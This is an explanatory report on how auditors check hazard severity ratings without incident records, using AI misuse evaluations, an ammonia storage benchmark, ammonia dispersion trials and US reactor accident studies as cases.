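# Auditing severity ratings in AI hazard and misuse assessments when no incidents are on record

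## What a severity rating claims and how it can be wrong

A severity rating is a judgement, on a stated scale, of how much harm would follow if a hazard led to an actual event. Safety engineers rate aircraft faults, chemical plants and weapon systems this way, security analysts rate software flaws, and AI developers make related judgements about what a malicious user could do with a model. Organisations use the ratings to decide which hazards to deal with first and how much protection to pay for.

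Auditors usually check whether a severity rating is too high or too low by comparing it with an incident record, a collection of documented events in which the hazard caused harm. Actuaries who model floods, for example, can compare their models with flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AI risk modelling, where the catastrophes being modelled have not happened. Waiting for them in order to test the models would defeat the models' purpose. Chemical, nuclear and biodefence assessors faced the same problem earlier.

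### Hazard, severity, likelihood and risk

Fields define hazards slightly differently. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for military programmes, counts any real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned harmful event. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014), a critique of quantitative risk assessment, uses the word more narrowly, for a state of the system that can cause harm without anything else going wrong. A corroded pipe is a hazard under the first definition, but under the second the hazard may begin only when the pipe leaks. The choice of definition affects the severity rating because leaks cause more harm on average than corroded pipes, many of which never leak.

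The other terms are more settled. Severity is the size of the harm if the harmful event happens. Likelihood is the probability or frequency of that event, and risk combines severity and likelihood.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a typical severity scale in its *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024). The scale is below, without the criteria for unmanned aircraft.

| Level | Outcomes at this level |
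|---|---|
| 5, Minimal | Negligible effect on safety |
| 4, Minor | 1–2 minor injuries, or minor damage to a manned aircraft |
| 3, Major | 1–2 serious injuries, 3 or more minor injuries, or substantial damage to a manned aircraft |
| 2, Hazardous | 1–2 deaths without loss of a manned aircraft, loss of a manned aircraft without deaths, or 3 or more serious injuries |
| 1, Catastrophic | 3 or more deaths, or loss of a manned aircraft with at least 1 death |

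The same label can mean different things on different scales. On the Department of Defense's four-level scale, a single death or a $10 million loss is Catastrophic. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk much higher, at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The top level of the FAA's scale has no upper limit. Three deaths and three thousand both fall in it, so an assessor could misjudge the toll by a factor of a thousand without changing the rating.

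The FAA tells its assessors to rate the severity of each outcome separately and to ignore likelihood. Assessors account for likelihood when they work out the risk, so lowering an outcome's severity rating because it is rare would discount it twice.

A misuse evaluation tests whether, and how much, an AI model would help someone do deliberate harm. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task, or a harmless proxy for one, with the model than without it. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues find that the definitions of these thresholds are largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" refers to a real concern about biological weapons, but two evaluators could apply it differently without either breaking a rule.

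Their more basic complaint is that a capability is a source of risk and should not be mistaken for the risk itself. A capability test shows that a model can do something, but it doesn't measure how likely or how severe the resulting harm would be. Anyone who derives a severity rating from such a test is therefore also assuming that the test task resembles the real one and that people with bad intentions would get the same help from the model as the testers did. They are also assuming how much damage the attack would do, which depends on targets and defences as much as on AI. An auditor has to examine all of these assumptions, since the test score supports none of them.

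### Worst case, worst credible case and expected harm

One hazard can have many outcomes, so the question of how bad it would be has more than one correct answer. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes a worst-case consequence as a deliberately high estimate for the most severe accident the assessors have identified. Its example is a vessel whose entire toxic contents reach the most vulnerable area in the most harmful way. The worst credible case is the most severe outcome the assessor finds plausible. Expected severity is the average harm across all outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome given that the event has happened. The institute's definition of "consequence", which InformIT reprints, is narrower than expected severity because it covers the expected effects of one specified outcome rather than an average over all of them.

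Suppose that 90% of leaks from a tank of toxic gas kill nobody, 9.9% kill two people, and 0.1% send the whole contents towards a town and kill 500. An assessor who rates the worst case records 500 deaths. A second, who considers a one-in-a-thousand outcome too remote to be credible, records two. A third, who calculates the expected toll, gets 0.099 × 2 + 0.001 × 500, or about 0.7. All three agree on every fact about the tank. Going by deaths alone, the worst case would be Catastrophic on the FAA's scale and the worst credible case Hazardous, and the scale has no level for a fraction of a death. On the Department of Defense's scale, both cases would be Catastrophic, so the ratings would not show that the first two assessors disagree.

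The expected figure depends mostly on the single outcome that the worst-credible rating leaves out, which contributes 0.5 of the 0.7. That outcome's probability is also the number for which an assessor is likely to have the least evidence. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected toll would rise to about five.

The chemical engineers' glossary uses the words "plausible or reasonably believable", which leaves assessors to judge when an outcome is too remote to rate. Under the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), assessors may disregard any effect with a probability below 1 × 10⁻¹¹. Likelihood therefore determines whether an outcome gets a severity rating, though not what the rating is. So two assessors who disagree about whether a disaster is credible are disagreeing about likelihood, and better estimates of the death toll will not settle the matter.

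Assessors also disagree because they make different assumptions about safeguards. One may rate the tank with its automatic shut-off valve working and another without it. The FAA allows a team to count an existing control only if objective evidence confirms that the control is there. Similarly, if one team tests an AI model with its misuse filters on and another tests it with them off, their ratings describe different things.

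### Overrating and underrating

Overrating means assigning a higher severity than the evidence supports, and underrating means assigning a lower one. Overrating directs money and attention to the wrong hazard or leads to needless restrictions, such as a developer withholding a useful model from people who would have used it well. If an organisation issues a string of alarming ratings with little evidence, people will also be less likely to believe the next one, even if it is correct. Underrating leaves out safeguards that the true severity would have justified, and the mistake may not become clear until the harm occurs.

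Overrating is probably harder to discover after the fact than underrating. If a developer adds strong safeguards because of a high rating and nothing bad happens, the rating may have been too high, or the safeguards may have worked.

An error matters more when the rating is close to a threshold at which the decision changes. Rae and colleagues make this point about likelihood. If an aircraft system may develop a dangerous fault at most once in a million flight hours, and the assessed rate is 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the total error must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁷ or an unsafe system could pass. The same holds for severity. On the FAA's scale, estimating three deaths instead of two moves a hazard from Hazardous to Catastrophic, while an error of several hundred deaths within the top level leaves the rating unchanged. An auditor with limited time should start with the ratings closest to a threshold.

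Assessors sometimes underrate risk because of how they divide up the problem. The FAA warns its teams against splitting one hazard into many similar ones, which can turn a few high-risk entries into a longer list of low-risk ones. It also asks them to consider the combined effect of minor failures that occur together. In AI, underrating more often comes from leaving scenarios out. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suspected that many current models give only a lower bound on risk, because modellers can include only a small selection of the possible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues say capability tests can overstate or understate risk because they leave out how attackers and defenders would behave.

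A rating is precautionary when the assessor chooses a higher level because the evidence cannot rule it out, without having shown that it applies. An auditor who finds no proof of severe harm has not refuted such a rating, because the assessor did not claim to have proof. The auditor should check whether the evidence leaves severe harm possible, and whether the assessor has said what further evidence would rule it out.

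### What an empty record proves

Suppose that a plant has run for 40 years without a major accident and that its risk assessment predicts one such accident in a million years. It is tempting to take the 40 years as support for the assessment. A short calculation gives the strength of that support. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in 40 years is e^(−40λ). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

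λ = ln(20) / 40 ≈ 3/40 = 0.075 per year

The plant's accident-free record gives grounds for rejecting rates above about one accident every 13 years, but it provides almost no evidence about lower rates. This upper bound is 75,000 times the rate the assessment claims. Lowering it to the claimed rate of one in a million per year would require three million years without an accident.

If the true accident rate is one in a million years, the chance of 40 years without an accident is 99.996%. If the true rate is one in a thousand years, the chance is still 96%. Forty years without an accident therefore favour the safer figure by a factor of only 1.04, although the two rates differ by a factor of a thousand. Rae and colleagues also consider a forty-year lifetime and a million-year claim, and they call the absence of an accident "negligible evidence" that the assessment was correct.

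All of this concerns likelihood, whereas severity is the amount of harm given that the accident has happened. The expression e^(−40λ) contains no term for the amount of harm. If one assessor expected ten deaths from an accident and another expected ten thousand, 40 years without an accident give them no reason to bring their estimates closer together. An empty record puts a weak limit on how frequent accidents are, but it contains no direct data on how severe one would be.

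A record that does contain incidents can also be uninformative if the worst outcomes are a small share of the total. In the tank example, a list of 100 leaks would contain no 500-death disaster about nine times out of ten.

Precursors can partly make up for the lack of recorded incidents. A precursor is a real event that completed part of the path to a severe accident without causing the severe harm. When an effect has rarely or never occurred, the FAA lets its teams base predictions at every severity level on events in which an aircraft was in imminent danger but avoided an accident. This method requires records of near-accidents, and Jackson and colleagues find that those for AI catastrophes are poorly documented.

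The calculation above also assumed that observers would have noticed and recorded any accident. That is reasonable for an explosion at a plant but much less so for misuse of software. If only one event in ten is recorded, the upper bound after 40 years with no recorded events rises from 0.075 to 0.75 per year. The workshop participants had similar worries about AI incident data, including selective reporting and developers who publicise successes but not failures. It is also hard to attribute incidents to AI, because public trackers of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI contributed, even where other sources confirm that it did. The baseline for measuring uplift will get worse too, because once attackers routinely use AI, there will be few attacks without it left for comparison.

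### Agreement and accuracy

Without outcomes, an auditor can still check whether different people arrive at the same rating. A method is reliable if it gives similar results when different people use it or when it is used at different times, and valid if its ratings are right. Rae and colleagues treat reliability as a precondition for accuracy, and conclude that studies of reliability can rebut a claim of accuracy but cannot confirm one. Independent teams with identical source data have produced estimates for the same accident that differ by a factor of more than 1,000, which means at least one team was wrong by a factor of 30 or more, whatever the true value is. Close agreement proves much less, because the teams may have read the same handbook or overlooked the same scenario.

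There is also more than one view of what "right" means here, and *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reviews those in the literature. Under one definition by the risk researchers Aven and Heide, which Rae and colleagues discuss, an assessment is valid if its numbers are close to the true risk. Under another of Aven and Heide's definitions, it is valid if its probabilities adequately describe the assessor's uncertainty. An assessment of an event that has never happened might meet the second definition even if no one can show that it meets the first.

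For ratings in categories, the common measure of reliability is kappa. It is needed because two raters will agree on some items by luck, and raw agreement includes the luck. With p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each label 30 of 100 hazards "severe" and the rest "not severe", and they agree on 70. If they were rating at random in those proportions, they would both say "severe" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the hazards and "not severe" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29.

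The 70% agreement is weaker than it sounds. Both raters called 15 hazards severe and 55 not severe, and each called another 15 severe that the other did not. When one rater calls a hazard severe, the other agrees only half the time. Raw agreement becomes more misleading as severe ratings become rarer. If each rater used the label for only 5% of items, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and a report that quoted only that percentage would make the raters seem highly consistent even though kappa was zero.

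A high kappa is still only evidence of reliability. Two raters who apply the same mistaken rule without a slip will score 1.

### Methods of audit without incidents

The cases use the following methods, some of them in combination.

- Replication exercise: independent teams assess the same hazard from the same information and compare results.
- Recalculation: analysts redo an old consequence estimate with newer data and models.
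- Outside review: specialists who took no part in the assessment search it for flaws, sometimes with a catalogue such as the one by Rae and colleagues.
- Agreement statistics: several raters score the same items, and kappa or a similar measure corrects for chance.
- Expert elicitation with calibration questions: specialists give numerical estimates and also answer questions that have, or will have, a known answer.
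- Planted-error test: auditors put deliberately false estimates into an assessment to see whether its reviewers notice.
- Partial validation: auditors test single components of a risk model against evidence when they cannot test its overall result.
- Uplift trial: participants attempt a proxy task with or without the AI model.
- Comparison with precursors and later incidents: auditors set a rating against events that came close to the harm, or that happened after the rating.

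## An ammonia plant assessed by independent teams

European researchers have run two replication exercises in which independent teams assessed the same ammonia storage hazards. Ammonia is toxic, some plants store thousands of tonnes of it, and a large leak can send a cloud over nearby homes. Planners need to know how far such a cloud could reach, but most storage sites will never have a serious leak to learn from.

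Eleven teams took part in the Benchmark Exercise on Major Hazards Analysis, which ran from 1988 to 1990. Their risk estimates differed greatly, but Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. A new exercise, also called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 with seven teams. Its organisers planned it in phases to find out where the disagreement came from.

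### From shared data to fixed scenarios

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives the final results of ASSURANCE. The teams assessed a real plant that supplied a fertiliser factory. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia at −33 °C, ten pressurised tanks of up to 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a truck station.

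The organisers first gave every team the same plant documents, arranged a site visit and answered questions. They invented the plant's surroundings and weather because its owners wanted it to stay anonymous. They also assumed that more people lived nearby than really did. Estimates become less certain far from a plant, where doses are low, so a sparse population nearby would by itself have made the teams' results differ more.

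Each team then searched for hazards using its preferred methods. All seven found the most important accidents. Some sorted consequences by the rate of release and others by the total amount released or the distance affected, but the resulting categories correlated well. Their vocabulary was less consistent, and "catastrophic event" meant different things to different teams.

In the next phase, the teams carried out full quantitative assessments with their own models and data. They also assessed a common list of 11 accidents, such as the rupture of a particular pipe or tank. Finally, the organisers set common values for some inputs and asked the teams to recalculate. If a difference between the teams' results disappeared, their different values for those inputs had caused it.

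*Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods Applied to a Virtual Hydrogen Refuelling Station*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes a later exercise on an imaginary hydrogen filling station that also ended up with two stages. The organisers added fixed scenarios after letting participants choose their own methods had produced results too varied to compare. One participant had put more than 20 scenarios in the red zone of its risk matrix, while another had put every event in the green zone. The two had divided their severity and likelihood scales differently, so part of the disagreement was about where the red zone begins. An auditor who compared only the colours could have mistaken that part for a disagreement about how dangerous the hydrogen was.

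### How far the teams disagreed

The ASSURANCE teams' estimates of how often accidents happen differed more than their estimates of consequences. For the rupture of a 10-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank, their estimates ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, a factor of 20,000. One team considered only 10 metres of pipe while others considered 800 or 900, and one team assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. When all the teams assumed 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, the estimates differed by a factor of only six.

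Common inputs did not always bring the teams' estimates closer together. Estimates for a broken connection between a truck and its unloading arm still differed by a factor of 14,000. One team had split this accident into four causes, found data for only one and guessed the rest, and the guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the factor would have been 40. Lauridsen and colleagues mention only this exception to the improvement, but their tables show another. The spread for a ruptured truck tank grew from a factor of about 150 to more than 3,000 because one team raised its estimate over 600-fold.

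The organisers compared consequences by the distance at which the ammonia concentration in the air falls to 6,200 parts per million. Half an hour at that concentration would kill about 1% of those exposed. The table gives the results for six of the 11 accidents, assuming light wind and stable air, conditions in which a cloud disperses slowly. Each ratio is the highest estimate divided by the lowest, and the frequencies are the recalculated ones.

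| Accident | Frequency ratio | Ratio of amounts released | Toxic distance, metres | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's tank ruptures | 248 | not given | 65–10,000 | 154 |
| 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 6 | 6 | 80–3,466 | 43 |
| Refrigerated storage tank ruptures | 50 | not given | 250–4,755 | 19 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 615 | 8 | 118–2,300 | 19 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 33 | not given | 570–3,800 | 7 |
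| Truck's unloading arm fails | 14,000 | 13 | 200–680 | 3 |

Across all 11 accidents, the median ratio was 44 for frequency and 10 for toxic distance. For the seven accidents with figures for the amount released, that amount differed by factors of 6 to 37.

Rae and colleagues report that, across several exercises of this kind, estimates of the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release differed by up to a factor of a million. For consequences alone, the largest difference in ASSURANCE was the factor of 154 in toxic distance.

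But comparing distances understates the disagreement about severity. The number of people a cloud reaches depends on its area, which grows with the square of the distance if the cloud keeps its shape. If people lived evenly spread around the plant, the factor of 7 in distance for the pressurised tank would mean about 44 times as many people in the cloud, and the factor of 43 for the refrigerated pipe would mean more than 1,800 times as many. Estimates of deaths could therefore differ about as much as estimates of frequency.

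### Why the toxic distances differed

The ship accident had the widest spread because the teams did not know enough about what happens when refrigerated ammonia spills onto water. They agreed that some of it dissolves and some evaporates, but their figures for the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. The estimates were closer together for a stronger wind and less stable air, running from 185 to 3,100 metres, a factor of 17 instead of 154. Two of the teams put the distance in stable air at exactly 10,000 metres, both for the lethal concentration and for one six times lower. That was probably the limit of their calculations, in which case the real disagreement may have been larger.

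For the refrigerated storage tank, the teams' answers differed mainly because they defined the accident differently. The tank stands inside a concrete wall that can hold its contents. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the ammonia escapes into the air at once. Others assumed that the steel tank breaks but the concrete holds, so vapour escapes only through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof breaks. Better physical modelling would not have brought the answers together, because the teams were rating different accidents.

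The teams also made their own assumptions about how quickly staff or automatic systems would close the valves on a broken pipe. For a 20-inch pipe, their estimated release rates differed by a factor of only 2.3, but their estimates of the total amount released ranged from 47 to 750 tonnes, a factor of 16.

Analysts had to make more choices to predict how the gas would spread. Ammonia gas is lighter than air, but a cold cloud full of droplets can be heavier and stay near the ground, so they had to decide whether to use a model for heavy gas or one for gas that drifts with the wind. Some of the models accepted only a constant rate of release. When the rate changed over time, the analyst had to choose whether to enter the average, the maximum or something in between.

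Lauridsen and colleagues scored these causes by their importance to the calculated risk. The definition of the scenario got five stars, more than any other cause, including every factor in the frequency estimates. The choice between light, neutral and heavy gas models got four. Differences between the dispersion codes got three, as did the analyst's general caution. Flow from a short pipe, where the physics is well understood, got one. An auditor who finds two very different severity ratings should therefore check that both assessors had the same accident in mind before examining their models.

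A team's own margin of error doesn't reliably show how far its estimate will differ from those of other teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the range of the teams' best estimates.

### A check against real ammonia clouds

If one team estimates the toxic distance at 65 metres and another at 10,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 12 or more. Even if they had agreed, they could have made the same mistake. Finding out whether their estimates are right requires comparing them with something other than another estimate.

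Researchers can test part of the calculation without an accident by deliberately releasing ammonia in an empty place and measuring the cloud, much as laboratory trials of AI uplift test part of a misuse rating without an attack. *Summary of Results from the Jack Rabbit III International Model Inter-Comparison Exercise* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes two such sets of trials. In the Desert Tortoise trials of 1983, researchers in Nevada released between 10 and 41 tonnes at a time and measured concentrations mainly at 100 and 800 metres. The FLADIS trials in Sweden in 1993 and 1994 were much smaller, with less than 1 kg of ammonia released per second and sensors at about 20, 70 and 240 metres.

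Between 2021 and 2024, modelling teams from Europe and North America tried to reproduce three trials from each set. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) reports on 27 sets of results from 21 teams. At a given distance, the predicted concentrations spanned up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. Most models still met the usual acceptance criteria with appropriate inputs, and no type of model was better than the rest. Simple charts based on past experiments could do as well as detailed simulations of the airflow.

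The conference slides by Gant, Chang and colleagues (2022), which share their paper's title, list interim results for each model. In the first Desert Tortoise trial, 17 of 19 predictions were too high at 100 metres, and the median prediction was about twice the measured concentration. At 800 metres, 14 of the 19 were too low, and the median was about two-thirds of the measurement. Errors like these would lead assessors to overrate the danger beside the plant and underrate it further away, where the public is more likely to live.

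The extremes were much further off. Predictions for Desert Tortoise ranged from 15 times too low to almost nine times too high, and those for FLADIS from 57 times too low to 30 times too high. The 30-fold overprediction came from a German hazard assessment model that is conservative by design. The 15-fold underprediction came from ARGOS, a model that does not work well for releases this small. ARGOS is not on the final list of models in *Jack Rabbit III (JRIII) Model Inter-Comparison Exercise*, a web page from the dispersion modelling liaison committee ADMLC, so the final results may not include that error.

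The same slides include a case of teams agreeing on a wrong answer. Four groups used a program called PHAST to predict the results of the FLADIS 9 trial. Three of them predicted concentrations at 20 metres that were within 0.3% of one another, but the measured concentration was 3.3 times higher. The fourth group, from the consultancy DNV, came within 20% of the measurement.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, one of the four groups, traced the difference to the state of the ammonia as it left the nozzle. According to HSE (2022), the recorded pressure and temperature corresponded to vapour in PHAST, and every group except DNV modelled the release as vapour. In the trial, the ammonia was almost entirely liquid. Without the measurement, an auditor would probably have treated DNV's result as the outlier.

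Teams can also agree on a wrong answer when they use different software. In another FLADIS trial, three airflow simulations, each from a different program, predicted concentrations at about 240 metres that were within a factor of 1.7 of one another. All three were too high, by factors of 3.4 to 5.8.

Passing such a test supports only part of a severity rating. The organisers gave the modellers the release rate and the weather, and the ground was flat and open. So the trials did not test how the teams would have defined the accident, which was the most important source of disagreement in ASSURANCE, or how many people a given dose would kill. All six releases were jets of pressurised ammonia over land, whereas the ASSURANCE teams had disagreed most about refrigerated ammonia on water. The largest Desert Tortoise release was less than half the contents of one pressurised tank at the ASSURANCE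 plant, and a tiny fraction of the 15,000 tonnes in the refrigerated tank.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Published accounts of Desert Tortoise put the share of ammonia that fell to the ground as liquid at 5% to 36%, partly because rain had left standing water on the site. The results had been public for decades, so nobody was predicting them blind, and the organisers revised some of the inputs during the exercise after finding that the predictions were sensitive to the assumed shape of the vapour source. A model may well do worse on a release whose outcome nobody knows yet. The organisers are using what they learned to plan new large releases, the Jack Rabbit III trials.

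### The case for several analyses that disagree

A risk assessment can be useful even if its final number is wrong. Rae and colleagues discuss a defence of quantitative assessment by the risk analyst George Apostolakis, who argued that working out the total risk helps people set priorities among scenarios, combine knowledge from different disciplines and see where they need more research. He chose not to defend the total figure itself. Rae and colleagues accept that several very different analyses of one system could each contain valuable safety insights, and suggest that commissioning several from people with different backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about a hazard.

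ASSURANCE gives this argument some support. A plant manager who had hired only one team would not have learned that "catastrophic rupture" could mean three different things, or that a toxic distance depended on a guess about how fast someone closes a valve. The teams were also better at ranking accidents than at putting numbers on them. All six that calculated frequencies placed the rupture of a truck tank among the least likely accidents. The seventh team placed it among the most likely, but had only counted the independent failures it would require, without considering how probable each one was.

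Rae and colleagues add that practitioners believe quantifying risk makes systems safer, but nobody has tested this against a control. Some decisions also need more than a ranking. A planner who wants to keep new housing out of the lethal zone around the pressurised tanks has to choose a radius, and the teams' answers would rule out housing on either about 1 square kilometre or about 45.

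## Reactor accident consequences recalculated

Planners also need to know how far the effects of a nuclear accident could spread. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its contractors have estimated this several times for the same two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. Neither plant has had a severe accident, so each new study could only correct the previous one's calculations. Between 1982 and 2012, the estimate of early deaths from a severe accident at Peach Bottom fell from 92 to almost none.

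### How analysts calculate the harm

The calculation begins with how much of each radioactive substance in the reactor core escapes, and how soon. A late release gives people more time to leave and operators more time to restore cooling. Analysts then use weather data to estimate where the wind carries the material and how much falls to the ground. In *Overview of MACCS and MACCS2 Development Efforts*, Young describes the remaining steps in a computer program from Sandia National Laboratories, which cover protective measures, the ways radiation reaches people and its effects on their health.

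Analysts count early deaths and cancer deaths separately. Early deaths follow soon after a very high radiation dose, and almost nobody dies this way below a certain dose. Cancer deaths come years later, and analysts usually assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small. Halving every dose would therefore halve the number of cancer deaths, but it could prevent almost all early deaths if it brought everyone below the lethal range.

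### The Lewis review of 1978

A government study in 1957 gave only an upper bound for the consequences of a large accident, because nobody thought the probability could be estimated. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) tried to estimate both the probability and the consequences. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that the consequences would be no larger than those of other accidents, such as fires and dam failures. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the government's director of regulation, agreed that the risk was very low but found parts of the consequence calculation optimistic.

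In 1977, the NRC asked seven specialists to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had understated the uncertainty. The NRC then stopped regarding the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, according to an NRC statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group.

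The reviewers' chapter on health effects bears more directly on severity. Rasmussen's team had assumed that people with high doses would receive careful supportive treatment. With that treatment, a dose of 510 rads (an older unit of radiation dose) would kill half of the people who received it within 60 days. With minimal treatment, 340 rads would kill half, and about three times as many people would die overall. The reviewers thought supportive treatment was likely, but nobody had shown that hospitals could provide it on that scale, or even planned it well. The estimated early death toll therefore depended partly on an untested assumption about medical care.

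For cancer, the team had assumed that a given dose adds a fixed number of cases. The evidence did not exclude the possibility that radiation instead multiplies the existing cancer rate, which would raise the estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 4, depending on how long the effect lasts.

The reviewers also checked the research behind one input, the team's assumption that radioactive iodine is only a tenth as harmful to the thyroid as X-rays. The team had cited a study in which few patients developed thyroid nodules, but that study offered another explanation for this, that the doses had been high enough to destroy the thyroid.

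The reviewers thought the study's range for delayed effects such as cancer was too narrow because its health team had not represented the full spectrum of scholarly opinion. They judged that raising the upper limit to about five times the study's values, and certainly no more than ten, would cover most of the disagreement among experts.

### The release assumed in 1982

The NRC later asked Sandia how far new reactors should be from population centres. *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues, 1982) applied five standard releases, derived from the Reactor Safety Study, to 91 sites so that the answer would not depend on the design of any one reactor.

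In the worst of these, SST1, the core is severely damaged, and all safety systems and the containment (the strong building around the reactor) fail after an hour and a half. The release contains 45% of the core's iodine and 67% of its caesium. This assumption produced the 92 early deaths at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry. In the next release, SST2, equipment in the containment still removes some of the radioactive material, and the large leak comes after three hours. With SST2, the average number of early deaths at typical plants was zero.

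The table compares this change with the alternatives that Lewis and colleagues considered. The SST1 figures assume 50 people per square mile around the plant.

| Input changed | Early deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Release: SST2 instead of SST1 | From 47–140 to 0 | Fall from 730–860 to 95–140 |
| Medical care: minimal instead of supportive | About triple | No change |
| Dose that kills half with supportive care: 400 or 600 rads instead of 510 | About double, or halve | No change |
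| Cancer model: radiation multiplies the existing rate | No change | Rise by a factor of 1.5 to 4 |

An auditor checking whether 92 deaths was too high would learn most by testing the release, because none of the other changes in the table could have reduced the early deaths to zero. Aldrich and colleagues also analysed the effects of weather, population and emergency response, but the release was the input they had taken from 1975 and applied to every plant regardless of its design.

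NRC staff already suspected that the release estimate was too large. According to NRC slides on Aldrich and colleagues' study, action on siting was delayed because much smaller estimates were expected. This was long before the NRC published its recalculation for the two plants.

### A calculated release in its place

In *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*, Chang, Schaperow and colleagues (2012) set out to replace such assumptions with realistic estimates. They used MELCOR, a program that simulates how a core heats up and melts, how the containment responds and where the radioactive material goes. By then, analysts could draw on decades of research into steam explosions, the failure of overheated pipes and the chemical forms in which radioactive substances escape. Plant staff worked through each accident in tabletop exercises so that the team could estimate how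 long emergency actions would take.

In reactors like Surry, hot water from the core flows through thin tubes in a steam generator. If a tube bursts during an accident, radioactive material can bypass the containment. In one simulation of such an accident, a larger pipe inside the containment broke soon after the tube, so most of the material stayed in the building. Analysts had long expected a large, early release. The NRC cautions that the result may not apply to every reactor of this type.

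The table gives results for accidents in which operators do not use the extra emergency equipment that the NRC required after the attacks of September 2001. A blackout here means the loss of all alternating current. In a long-term blackout, some cooling continues until the batteries run down, while in a short-term blackout, cooling stops almost at once. The last column is the average chance that, if the accident happened, someone living within 10 miles would die of cancer caused by it.

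| Plant and accident | Frequency per year | Release begins | Chance of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, long-term blackout | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 hours | 9 in 100,000 |
| Peach Bottom, short-term blackout | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 hours | 20 in 100,000 |
| Surry, long-term blackout | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 45 hours | 5 in 100,000 |
| Surry, short-term blackout | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 hours | 9 in 100,000 |
| Surry, short-term blackout with burst tube | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 hours | 30 in 100,000 |
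| Surry, pipe breaks outside containment | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 13 hours | 30 in 100,000 |

The broken pipe at Surry released 16% of the core's iodine. The other accidents generally released between 0.5% and 2% of the iodine and caesium, compared with 45% of the iodine and 67% of the caesium in SST1. The calculated risk of early death for people within a mile of the plant's boundary was about 10⁻¹⁴ for the broken pipe. It was zero for every other accident.

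These are risks per person, which can look small even when the total harm is not. If 100,000 people lived within 10 miles and each person's chance of cancer death were 30 in 100,000, that would mean 30 deaths. The pipe break is one of the two worst accidents in the table by severity alone, but the NRC also multiplies that chance by the frequency of each accident and concludes that the pipe break poses no greater cancer risk than the blackouts.

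The fall from 92 early deaths to almost none does not show the effect of the release alone, because the NRC had also updated its models of evacuation and other steps. The cancer comparison better isolates that effect. Tinkler, a member of the SOARCA team, noted in a draft that the 1982 study gave no cancer results at comparable distances. The team therefore put the old SST1 release into its new model for each plant and recalculated the risk.

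The cancer risk fell by less than the release did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the NRC, obtained a draft from October 2010. According to its *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident*, the draft put the average risk within 50 miles only three times lower than with the 1982 release. According to the final report, cancer risk responds differently from early deaths because most of it comes from small doses over many years to people who return home after an evacuation. Authorities let people return only if the dose is below about 500 millirem a year. A larger release would keep more people away for longer, but it would not raise that limit.

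The assumption about low doses became more important once the releases were smaller. If doses below the normal background level cause no cancer, SOARCA's cancer risks fall by a further factor of 3 for the larger releases and 100 for the smaller ones. An auditor who corrects the most influential input therefore has to check again which input matters most.

### Whether the new estimates are too low

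Chang and colleagues write that a major motive for SOARCA was to address the conservative aspects of earlier analyses. A team looking for overrated severity is more likely to find it than to find underrated severity, so the accidents SOARCA left out deserve as much attention as its results.

SOARCA mostly covered accidents with an estimated frequency of at least one in a million per year, or one in ten million if the containment failed early or the release bypassed it. It excluded accidents at several reactors at once, accidents during shutdown, fires and leaks in spent fuel pools, and attacks. It also excluded the accident closest to SST1, an earthquake strong enough to break open the containment while damaging the core, because the size of the hole was too uncertain. SOARCA therefore did not show that a release like SST1 is impossible. The estimates fell partly because SOARCA replaced an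 assumed worst case with accidents that the NRC considered more likely.

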